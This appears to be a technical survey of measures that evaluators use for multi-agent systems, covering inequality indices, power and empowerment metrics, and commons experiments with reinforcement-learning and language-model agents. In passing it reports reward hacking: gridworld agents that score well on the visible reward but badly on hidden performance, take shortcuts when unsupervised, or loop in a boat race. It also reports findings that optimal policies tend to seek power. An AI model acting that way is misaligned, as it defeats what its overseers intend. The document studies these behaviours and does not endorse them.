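# Safety measures that no agent in the system pursues: inequality, relative power and the division of control

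## What an evaluator-side measure is

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, such as trading programs, warehouse robots or assistants built on language models, that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Each agent usually has its own goal. The evaluator is someone outside the system, for instance a regulator, a platform owner or a researcher, who judges how the system as a whole turned out. The evaluator may care about something else, such as how evenly the gains were distributed or whether one agent could have ruined the others. An evaluator-side measure is a quantity that the evaluator computes to judge the system and that appears in no agent's objective.

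Evaluator-side measures resemble some economic statistics. A government office publishes a figure for income inequality, although no household or firm tries to raise or lower that figure. This role, not the formula, makes a measure evaluator-side. If a designer writes the inequality figure into an agent's reward, the formula stays the same, but the agent now pursues the figure.

### Markov games, policies and returns

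Researchers usually model such systems as Markov games. A Markov game has a set of states, which describe the agents' situation, and a set of actions for each agent. At each step, all the agents choose an action at once. Their joint action, together with chance, determines the next state, and each agent receives its own numerical reward. Game theorists call the same object a "stochastic game" (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). A Markov game with only one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from its rewards.

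A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions: for each state, it assigns a probability to each available action. An agent's return is the total reward it collects over an episode, meaning one run of the environment from start to finish. For agent *i* in an episode of *T* steps,

$$R^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r^i_t$$

where $r^i_t$ is the reward that agent *i* receives at step *t*. The agent's objective is the quantity its training pushes upward. In most cases that is the expected return, often with later rewards counting somewhat less than early ones.

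A higher expected return means a better policy when there is only one agent, but an evaluator can learn less from an agent's return when it also depends on other agents' policies. Garrido-Merchán works through a small two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Under one fixed pair of policies, the first player's expected discounted return is 6.711, but the most that player could guarantee against an opponent making its best reply is 4.737. The extra 1.974 comes from the opponent's weak play, which an evaluator could not discover from the return alone.

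The agents together do not maximise any single number either. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, where they trained simulated agents to gather apples from a shared map. Apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also tag one another with a beam that removes the target from play for 25 steps. Each agent learned only from the apples it collected itself. To describe how the group fared, the researchers computed four measures: efficiency (total reward), equality, sustainability (how late in the episode, on average, the rewards arrive) and peace (how much of the time agents spend untagged). All four are evaluator-side measures because no agent's reward contained any of them.

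### Visible reward and hidden performance

Research on single agents already had a way of scoring an agent on something it does not pursue. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of small test worlds, each with a grid of at most ten by ten cells and two scoring functions. The agent sees and learns from the reward function, *R*. Without a superscript, *R* scores single steps rather than whole episodes. The researchers judge the agent by a performance function, *R\**, which the agent never observes and which captures what they want it to do.

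In one of these worlds, a punishment tile lies on the short route to the goal. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent then loses 30 points for stepping on the tile. In the other half, *R* deducts nothing for the tile, but *R\** still deducts 30 points. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports scores for a version of this world. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut scores 47 in visible return and 17 in hidden return, while the longer route scores 41 in both. Gallego calls the difference between visible and hidden return the safety gap, which is 30 points for the shortcut. In another world, a boat race, the boat collects 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can score as well by moving back and forth over one tile as by racing. *R\** counts progress around the track.

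Leike and colleagues call a problem a specification problem when *R* and *R\** differ. They call it a robustness problem when the two coincide and the difficulty lies elsewhere, for example in a test world that differs slightly from the training world. They tried two learning algorithms, and in four of the five specification worlds both learned to score well on *R* but scored badly on *R\**. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports similar gaps between the two scores when language models played text versions of the same worlds.

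### Properties that are no agent's job

Inequality does not fit well as another *R\**, because *R\** is a corrected version of one agent's goal. In the boat race, for example, one can state exactly what the boat should have done. Leike and colleagues treat *R\** as the "ground-truth" reward and observe that the specification problem would disappear if an agent could learn a reward function matching it.

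Suppose three agents gather apples, and one starts beside the richest patch. Each does exactly what its designer wanted, so every agent's safety gap is zero, but the harvest is still unequal. The inequality is a relation among the three returns, so it can't be attributed to any one agent's misbehavior. The gridworlds could not have shown this because each has only one learning agent. Leike and colleagues left out multi-agent problems because they found them harder to specify in that form.

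Sometimes the problem is that the designers gave each agent the wrong goal, and each should have wanted a fair harvest. But changing the agents' goals may not be enough. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a simulation in which language-model agents drew on a limited pool of computing power, each trying to do its own task as well as possible. Together they overused the pool, even though they received a report on the system's state every round. Prompts that put the system's rules above task quality raised overall efficiency, but the paper concludes that prompting alone is unlikely to be enough and that such systems may need coordination mechanisms or hard limits.

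We may also not want every agent to look after the whole system, because an agent that bids for a client, or books a scarce medical appointment for one, is supposed to take that client's side. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, make individual objectives part of their definition of an agent society. By that definition, a planner, a programmer and a reviewer working on one piece of software do not form a society, but profit-seekers in a market can. If agents acting for well-resourced users keep taking the scarce appointments, Lee and colleagues propose that the platform's owner respond with allocation caps or priority queues. The owner then needs to measure how concentrated the appointments are among users, but that measure need not be part of any agent's goal.

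A formal model can include such a measure. The model in *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023) has a social welfare function alongside the agents' rewards, though each agent still maximises only its own total reward. Checking the agents one by one is not an adequate substitute, because *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that two agents can each be safe on every possible input and still form an unsafe system together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work bridging AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers on the theme that safe individuals need not make a safe collective.

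### The gate

An evaluator can measure the group property discussed so far by comparing the agents' returns, but some group properties cannot be detected from the returns at all.

Suppose three agents live off a supply of 12 units a day that comes through a gate, and each receives 4. In system A, any agent can open the gate and none can close it. In system B, only agent 1 controls the gate, and it happens to share the supply equally. After 30 days, every agent in both systems has a return of 120.

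| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Return of each agent over 30 days | 120 | 120 |
| Most that agent 1 could take in a day | 4 | 12 |
| Most that agent 1 could cost agent 2 in a day | 0 | 4 |
| Agents able to change the split | none | agent 1 |

If agent 1 in system B kept everything from the first day, the returns would be 360, 0 and 0. But the realised returns are (120, 120, 120) in both systems, so no function of them can distinguish B from A, whether it is the sum, an index of inequality or any other statistic. The daily rewards are also the same, and the complete logs of states and actions can match too if agent 1 happens to open the gate each morning in system A. The systems differ only in what would follow from an action that agent 1 never takes.

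Using only returns, an evaluator could make the returns differ by running system B for longer, or with other policies in agent 1's place. This would be a different kind of measurement, because it would compare what happened with what happens when an agent behaves differently.

Political philosophers discuss a version of the gate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, which many people find absurd. Philosophical republicans therefore define freedom by the structure of the relationship, not by whether anyone happens to interfere. Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that the lightly taxed American colonists lived in servitude, because a power that could make them pay one penny could also take "the last penny they have". The Stanford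 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls the general principle the robustness requirement, which holds that people are secure only if they are also protected in the cases where others would like to interfere. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican argument to artificial intelligence.

Critics since William Paley in 1785 have objected that talk of domination is an obscure way of describing how secure someone is from interference. They would say that little is wrong in this respect if the master is reliably kind. The philosopher Philip Pettit replies that a person with a kind master still has a master. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute, because even the critics' view requires more information than the agents' returns. To judge how secure agent 2 is, an evaluator has to know how likely agent 1 is to stop sharing and how much agent 2 would then lose,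 and the record doesn't include the size of that loss. The worry is plausible for software too. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) lists ordinary reasons an agent departs from its usual policy, which are that it fails, an adversary attacks it, or its incentives change.

### Three families of measure

The rows of the table call for different kinds of calculation, and evaluator-side measures fall into three families accordingly.

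Reward measures summarise the rewards that the agents actually received. Examples are total reward and the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. They can be computed from a log of rewards alone, and an evaluator needs them to catch harm that has already happened, which measures of power can miss. Suppose a fixed mechanism behind the gate hands out rewards of 10, 1 and 1, and no agent can alter it. The outcome is very unequal even though no agent has power over another.

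Power measures calculate what agents could do if they chose to. Some concern an agent's own prospects. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), for example, treats power as the ability to pursue diverse goals. Others concern what one agent could do to another. Li and Dennis ask how far one agent could lower another's return by acting against it for a single step. If a step is one day, this is 0 in system A and 4 in system B. Li and Dennis's example shows why an evaluator needs such figures even when the agents share every goal. A team of agents can make goods separately or form an assembly line, which is faster but stops if any one agent stops. When all the agents receive the same reward, their returns are always equal, so an inequality index stays at zero however fragile the production process is. A high power reading is not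 necessarily a fault, since the assembly line produces more, and Li and Dennis make no claim about how power should be distributed.

Control measures start from an outcome, such as the daily split, and identify whose choices determine it. They are needed because agents can hold power jointly. Suppose the gate has two locks, agents 1 and 2 hold one key each, and the supply stays evenly divided unless both turn their keys. An evaluator who varies one agent's behaviour at a time, while the others keep sharing, will find, as in system A, that no agent can take more than 4 or reduce what another gets. But agents 1 and 2 can agree to cut off agent 3, which has no say in the decision.

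Once groups count, the evaluator has to decide which groups. The political scientist Keith Dowding has pointed out that some coalition of others can always stop any given person from acting, so if the evaluator counts every conceivable coalition, everyone is under everyone's control. One answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Frank Lovett, is to count only groups that have already worked out how to act together or are about to. For the two-key gate, the evaluator would have to find out whether agents 1 and 2 can communicate, and whether either has reason to expect the other to turn its key.

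## Inequality and other measures computed from rewards

Reward measures are the easiest of the three families to compute, but choosing one is harder. When all the agents on a team receive the same reward, that reward is the natural measure of how the team did. For agents with separate rewards, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers agree on reporting the total but have little consensus on how else to measure cooperation. Many measures, such as the amount of waste that agents clear from a river, fit only one game. The sustainability and equality measures that Perolat and colleagues introduced with their apple-gathering game are among the few that other researchers adopted.

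### The four social outcome metrics

For $N$ agents and an episode of $T$ steps, Perolat and colleagues define their four measures as follows. In the formulas, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over episodes. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

Sustainability is the average step at which rewards arrive, first for each agent and then across agents:

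$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r^i_t > 0\right]$$

In an episode of 1,000 steps, agents that eat at a steady pace throughout score about 500, while agents that eat every apple, evenly over the first 200 steps, score about 100. The number of apples eaten doesn't affect the score, so an agent that eats a single apple, at step 900, scores 900.

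Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step:

$$P = N - \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} d^i\right]$$

Here $d^i$ is the number of steps that agent $i$ spends in time-out. With twelve agents and no tagging, peace is 12, and each 25-step time-out in a 1,000-step episode lowers it by 0.025. The evaluator needs a record of the time-outs to compute peace, so it is not strictly a measure computed from rewards.

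Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the returns:

$$E = 1 - \frac{D}{2N\,(R^1 + \dots + R^N)}, \qquad D = \sum_{i,j} |R^i - R^j|$$

The double sum $D$ adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents and counts each pair twice. If three agents have returns of (4, 4, 4), every gap is zero and equality is 1. If the returns are (12, 0, 0), two pairs have a gap of 12, so $D$ is 48. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 12 = 72, so the Gini coefficient is 0.67 and equality is 0.33.

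Three agents cannot score lower than this unless some return is negative. In general, when one of $N$ agents takes the whole total $R$, there are $N-1$ pairs with a gap of $R$, and equality is

$$1 - \frac{2(N-1)R}{2NR} = \frac{1}{N}$$

The minimum equality score is therefore 0.5 for two agents, 0.2 for five and 0.08 for twelve. It is never 0, although papers often describe the scale as if it were. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) describes a Gini coefficient of 1 as perfect inequality, but its simulation has four agents, for which the standard formula cannot exceed 0.75. Because the minimum depends on the number of agents, evaluators should be careful about comparing equality scores between groups of different sizes.

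Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put $N-1$ in place of $N$ in the denominator, which makes the minimum exactly 0. This changes the score a good deal in small groups. In one of their experiments, two agents share an orchard where apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Some pairs learned from the average of both agents' rewards, so it made no difference to their training who ate the apples. One agent ended up cleaning while the other took nearly all the apples. Equality was 0.06 by Wei and colleagues' formula and would be 0.53 by Perolat and colleagues'.

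The $N-1$ version also has a drawback. If a group with returns of (12, 0) merges with an exact copy of itself, the returns become (12, 12, 0, 0). Half of the agents still hold everything, and the standard Gini coefficient stays at 0.5, but the $N-1$ version falls from 1 to 0.67, as if the group had become more equal. An evaluator can use either version but has to state which one.

### Axioms, Atkinson's index and the worst-off agent

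Economists justify an inequality index by the axioms it satisfies. Anonymity requires the index to stay the same when two agents swap returns. Scale invariance requires it to stay the same when every return is multiplied by the same positive factor, so (1, 1, 10) is as unequal as (100, 100, 1000). The Pigou–Dalton condition requires the index to fall when a better-off agent gives something to a worse-off one without reversing their order. For example, if the richest agent in (2, 6, 16) gives 1 to the middle one, the returns become (2, 7, 15) and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.39 to 0.36. The Gini coefficient satisfies all three axioms as long as no return is negative and the total is above zero.

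These axioms are value judgements, and an evaluator may not share them. Anonymity, for instance, means that an index cannot depend on who did the work. In the river experiment, the agent that did the cleaning went short of apples, but an index of returns would be the same if the idle agent had gone short instead. Wei and colleagues accounted for work by also applying the Gini formula to labour. Their equality score for labour was 0 because one agent did all of it.

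Even indices that satisfy the same axioms can disagree. The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a family of them in 1970:

$$A_\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{1}{\bar{R}}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (R^i)^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average return and $\varepsilon$ is a positive number that the evaluator chooses. At $\varepsilon = 1$, where the formula would divide by zero, the geometric mean of the returns takes the place of the large bracket and its exponent. A higher $\varepsilon$ gives more weight to the agents at the bottom. The result has a direct reading. If the index is 0.22, then an equal division of 78% of the total would be just as good, by the standard that $\varepsilon$ expresses, as the actual division of all of it.

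| Returns | Gini | Atkinson, ε = 1 | Atkinson, ε = 2 | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| (5, 5, 14) | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 5 |
| (2, 11, 11) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 2 |
| (2, 6, 16) | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 2 |
| (10, 30, 50) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 10 |

The Gini coefficient is the same for (5, 5, 14), where one agent is rich, and (2, 11, 11), where one agent is poor. Atkinson's index is much higher for the second, so an evaluator who worries mainly about deprivation has a reason to prefer Atkinson's index. But for any $\varepsilon$ of 1 or more, a single return of zero raises the index to its maximum of 1, so it cannot distinguish (6, 6, 0) from (12, 0, 0), whose Gini coefficients are 0.33 and 0.67.

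The simplest alternative is the return of the worst-off agent, which Woodgate and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. It isn't an inequality index, because it is higher for (10, 30, 50) than for (8, 8, 8), where returns are equal but everyone is worse off. It also doesn't change when wealth moves between agents who stay above the minimum.

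The amount that the worst-off agent receives is a useful check on the Gini coefficient. Woodgate and colleagues simulated agents that gather berries from allotments of unequal richness and can throw berries to one another. They compared ordinary learners with agents that earned extra reward for raising the lowest well-being in the group. Over 2,000 test episodes, the Gini coefficient of berries eaten was 0.14 for the ordinary learners and 0.06 for the others, a statistically significant difference. The agent that ate least had 3.79 berries among the ordinary learners and 4.50 among the others, which was not a significant difference. An evaluator who looked only at the Gini coefficient could easily overestimate how much more the hungriest agent ate. Its well-being, which also reflects health and the berries an agent is carrying, did improve significantly.

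### Reward scales, negative totals and chance

A scale-invariant index is guaranteed to stay the same only when all the returns change by the same factor. Rewards in reinforcement learning have no natural unit, and a designer can rescale one agent's rewards without changing what that agent should do. Suppose three agents have returns of (4, 4, 4) and the designer triples every reward of agent 1. This triples the expected return of each of agent 1's possible policies, so the best one is still the best. If all the agents behave as before, the returns become (12, 4, 4). The double sum is 32 and the denominator is 2 × 3 × 20 = 120, so the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.27, even though each agent collects the same number of apples as before.

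Adding a constant to the rewards causes a similar problem. If every agent also receives 0.1 per step for 1,000 steps, the returns become (112, 104, 104) and the Gini coefficient drops to 0.02. In an episode of fixed length, the added reward doesn't change the best policy either.

The remedy is to compute the index on something with a common unit, such as apples, money or hours of computing time. Woodgate and colleagues used berries. Eating a berry earned an ordinary learner a reward of 1.0 but a fairness-trained agent only 0.8, so training rewards would have been a poor basis for comparing the two societies.

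The formula fails when returns are negative. In the river game, a punishment beam takes 50 points from its target and 1 from its user. Wei and colleagues report that untrained agents fired it so often that returns at the start of training were negative. If two agents finish with returns of 10 and −40, the double sum is 100 and the denominator is 2 × 2 × (−30) = −120. The Gini coefficient is then −0.83 and equality is 1.83, above its supposed maximum of 1. With returns of 30 and −20, the gap between the agents is the same but equality is −1.5. With returns of 20 and −20, the denominator is zero and equality is undefined.

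Atkinson's index also needs positive returns. Adding a constant can make every return positive, but the choice of constant then largely determines the result, as the example with 0.1 per step shows. It is better to report the average gap between agents in reward units, without dividing by the total. This measure is not scale invariant, but it works for returns of any sign.

When rewards depend on chance, the Gini coefficient can differ depending on whether it is computed from expected returns or from the returns in each episode. Suppose a coin flip in each episode decides which of two agents gets all 12 units. Each agent's expected return is 6, so the Gini coefficient of expected returns is 0. But every episode ends in (12, 0) or (0, 12), which has a Gini coefficient of 0.5. Perolat and colleagues' formula for equality doesn't specify which returns to use, because unlike their formulas for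 the other three metrics, it doesn't include an average over episodes.

Inequality in realised returns and inequality in expected returns are both worth computing. The first doesn't distinguish the coin flip from a rule that gives everything to agent 1 every time, and the second doesn't distinguish it from an equal split. Which matters more depends on what the reward is. An agent that loses a batch of computing time today can catch up tomorrow, so its average may be a fair summary. Realised returns matter more for a patient who misses the only appointment this month, because having had a 50% chance of it doesn't help them.

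### The commons experiment

In a 2017 experiment, Perolat and colleagues tracked all four metrics while agents learned to gather apples. Each agent had its own small neural network, which estimated how much future reward each action would bring. At each step, an apple regrew on an empty spot with a probability of 0.1 if more than four apples remained nearby, and 0.01 if one or two did.

The group went through three phases. In the first, which the researchers call naïvety and which lasted roughly 900 episodes, agents wandered and ate the apples they found. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak. Agents found no benefit in tagging one another and stopped, so peace rose.

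Tragedy followed when the agents became so good at finding apples that the stock had no time to recover, and the map was bare about halfway through an episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Nearly all of the agents were worse off because every one of them had become more skilled at its own task.

In the phase the researchers call maturity, which began at about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their starting levels. Peace fell throughout the recovery. Agents had discovered that they could tag a rival with a beam to keep it away from scarce apples, and they kept doing so even when apples were less scarce. Because several agents were in time-out at any moment, fewer were harvesting, and the apples could grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, sustainability ended up considerably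 lower.

An evaluator looking only at efficiency would conclude that the group had solved its problem, without knowing it had done so by fighting. The group also fought more than it needed to. The researchers mixed trained taggers and non-taggers in various proportions and found that, late in training, an individual always did better by tagging, but the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag.

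Inequality appeared when agents could keep others out. In one set of experiments, only one agent in twelve had a working beam. It learned to guard a small territory and harvest its apples sustainably, and it earned more than the other eleven, who mostly exhausted the rest of the map. The researchers then gave every agent a beam and varied the walls. Inequality was higher on maps whose regions had a single entrance than on maps with several entrances or no walls. Three of the maps differed only in their walls, which is good evidence that ease of exclusion caused the inequality, at least in this game.

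The researchers also checked whether the same agent kept winning, which is another way to distinguish realised from expected returns. They tracked the agent that was most successful over the first 1,000 episodes. Its advantage eventually disappeared when the four walled regions were equally rich, but the other agents never caught up when apples grew more densely in one region. An evaluator could not have told these two situations apart using the Gini coefficient from a single episode.

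However, rewards can be highly equal even when agents ruin the commons. Wei and colleagues trained two agents on a later version of the apple game. Purely selfish learners reached an equality of 0.99, the highest of the four methods compared, but they left hardly any apples on the map and collected 0.49 per step. Agents trained to value each other's returns had a slightly lower equality of 0.96 and collected 0.72 per step. The comparison used only one random seed, so the exact figures may not mean much. Language models show the same pattern more starkly.

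### Language-model agents in GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, adapted these metrics for language models. Their simulation, GovSim, puts five agents around a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, see what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Five agents that catch 10 tons each can therefore keep fishing indefinitely, and each would catch 120 tons over a full 12-month run. Two other scenarios, about grazing and river pollution, have the same arithmetic.

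Piatti and colleagues kept efficiency and equality, reported both on a scale up to 100, and added the number of months the resource survives. They tested fifteen models, with five runs per scenario. With the best model, GPT-4o, the resource lasted the full year in 53.3% of runs, and equality was 94.4. With Claude 3 Haiku, the resource always collapsed in the first month, but equality was still 91.0. Equality changed much more when the researchers added a newcomer, told to maximise its own profit, to an established group of four GPT-4o agents. It fell from 94.4 to 71.7, and the share of runs that lasted the year fell to 33.3%.

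High equality is perhaps unsurprising here because, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out, GovSim gives every agent the same role and the same right to fish. Five copies of one model in identical positions will often make the same choice, whether or not it is a good one.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with more models and with mixed groups. In some runs, the prompt also included a warning that the fish would decline if everyone took more than a sustainable amount.

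| Group of five | Months survived (max. 12) | Average catch per agent (max. 120) | Equality (max. 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with warning | 12.0 | 120.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 119.4 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 24.7 | 31.8 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 95.9 | 97.9 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 43.1 | 84.7 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 24.0 | 68.6 |
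| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | 23.6 | 81.1 |

Without the warning, each GPT-4o-mini agent took 20 tons in the first month, and together they emptied the lake. With it, they fished sustainably for a year and caught six times as much. Equality was perfect in both cases. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-0.5B's equality score of 31.8 is worse than it looks, because the lowest possible score for five agents is 20, not zero.

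Among the mixed groups, equality was lowest in the group of two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, probably because the DeepSeek-V3 agents held back in the first month and the others didn't. Ranking groups by equality alone would put this group below the group of five GPT-4o-mini agents, though both wrecked the fishery within a month. Each row comes from only a few runs, so the middle of the table is uncertain. For instance, the group of three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents lasted the year once and collapsed early twice.

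The Gini coefficient is more informative when a group can save itself at the expense of a member. Several later studies add political institutions to the lake. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds elections, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. In Rehm's version, an agent needs 7 units of fish a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and ran each five times per condition.

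When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of runs without self-government and 75.0% of runs with it lasted the year without starvation, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The Gini coefficient, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 7.9 without laws and 4.5 with them, which was also not a clear difference.

The harshest version of the lake cannot feed all five agents from fishing alone. With ordinary self-government, only 2.5% of runs succeeded. Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting raised this to 27.5%, as did giving the community a treasury of 100 units at the start. Rehm's success measure counts only starvation as failure, so it does not distinguish runs that expelled members from runs that kept everyone. The community expelled members in all eleven successful runs with extended reasoning, but kept all five in ten of the eleven with a treasury.

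The Gini coefficient was 17.4 with extended reasoning, 9.3 with the treasury and 8.7 with neither. Higher survival came with much higher inequality under extended reasoning but not with the treasury. Expelled agents stop earning, which probably explains much of the increase if the index includes them. An evaluator would need the survival and inequality figures, plus a count of the remaining agents, to notice the difference between the conditions.

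Combining such figures into one score can hide the difference again. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran GovSim with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct. The prompts described the agents' relations with one another, such as affection or hostility between two of them. The researchers compared all-positive with all-negative relations in groups of three agents, for each model and for three kinds of relation. The combined score was clearly higher with positive relations in 10 of 12 comparisons, by more than 80 points out of 100 for GPT-4.1. Scores with positive relations were not reliably higher than scores when the prompt left relations out.

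The combined score gives a quarter of the weight each to survival time, survival rate and avoiding overuse, and an eighth each to total catch and equality. Shen and colleagues list the equality component as "inequality", but their formula gives 1 for a perfectly equal group, so a higher value means more equality. With these weights, a group of three in which one agent takes every fish loses only about 8 points out of 100 for inequality. A group that shares equally also earns points for equality even if it exhausts the fish. By the same formula, Curvo and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini agents, who emptied the lake in a month, would score about 17 points, 12.5 of them for equality.

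## Measuring the power of one agent

The scores in the lake experiments measure what the agents did with their positions. As the gate example showed, such scores can miss power that an agent never uses. To measure that power, an evaluator has to work out what the agent could bring about if it tried.

Under what philosophers call the dispositional view, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure power this way, an evaluator has to decide how to combine abilities to do very different things. Researchers have tried averaging over goals, counting distinguishable outcomes and comparing whole sets of possible futures. All three approaches treat the other agents' policies as a fixed part of the environment, so they leave out how others might respond when an agent uses its power.

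### POWER: average success over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, and they needed a definition first. They work with a Markov decision process in which a reward function $R$ gives each state a number. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected return that an agent could get from state $s$ if $R$ were its goal, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Optimal value therefore measures how well the agent could achieve one goal, and POWER averages it over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of goals:

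$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in state $s$ and cannot change the reward for being there. The weights on the later steps, $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per future step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too. The agent's actual reward function doesn't appear in the formula.

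Suppose a robot is stuck forever at a dead end $s$. The evaluator draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The robot collects the same reward $R(s)$ at every future step, so its POWER is the average of $R(s)$ over these draws, which is 1/2.

Now suppose the robot stands at a fork. It can enter either of two rooms and stay there, so for each reward function it would pick the room with the higher reward. The probability that both rewards are below $x$ is $x^2$, so the average of the higher one is

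$$\int_0^1 (1-x^2)\,dx = \frac{2}{3}$$

The fork has more POWER than the dead end at every discount rate. In general, a choice among $k$ permanent rooms has a POWER of $k/(k+1)$. A third room raises it to 3/4, but a hundredth room hardly changes it.

An option adds less to POWER if the agent can use it only some of the time. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state, but it has to come back after each visit. With a discount rate of 0.9, the agent's POWER is 0.59, which is between the values for the dead end and the fork.

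POWER also differs between the two gates described at the start of the report, where every agent had a return of 120. If each way of splitting the supply counts as one state, agent 1's POWER is 1/2 in system A, where it can only have the equal split, and 2/3 in system B, where it can keep the equal split or take everything.

The definition assumes that the agent would find the best policy for any goal. This implies, oddly, that anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. They illustrate it with an environment that has five final states. Three are easy to find, but each of the other two requires one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, POWER is 5/6 for an agent that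 knows every route, 3/4 for one that knows the three easy routes and 1/2 for one that acts at random. An evaluator of a trained agent would usually want the second version, but has to find out what the agent knows.

### Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can convey

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that doesn't use goals. They treat the environment as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the input and a later state as the output. Suppose an observer sees only the later state and tries to infer which actions the agent took. The mutual information, $I$, is the number of bits that the observer learns on average. It depends on how often the agent takes each sequence of actions, and empowerment is its highest possible value, which engineers call the capacity of the channel. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives the formula for $n$ actions, in slightly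 different notation, as

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,S_n \mid S_0 = s)$$

The calculation is simple when each action has only one possible result. Mutual information is the observer's uncertainty about the final state minus the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the actions. Here the second term is zero because the actions determine the final state. The first term is largest when the agent's choices make all the reachable states equally likely. If there are $k$ of them, empowerment is $\log_2 k$ bits. It is 0 bits at the dead end, 1 bit at the fork and 3 bits if the agent can reach eight states.

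When results are uncertain, counting reachable states is not enough to measure an agent's power. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and each produces its own outcome 90% of the time and the other button's outcome 10% of the time. Empowerment is then 0.53 bits. If each button instead produces each outcome 50% of the time, empowerment is 0, even though both outcomes are reachable.

An evaluator can compute empowerment without asking what anyone wants, but control over trivial things then counts as much as control over important ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be, using the example of a person who has one of four goals and a robot that decides which controls respond.

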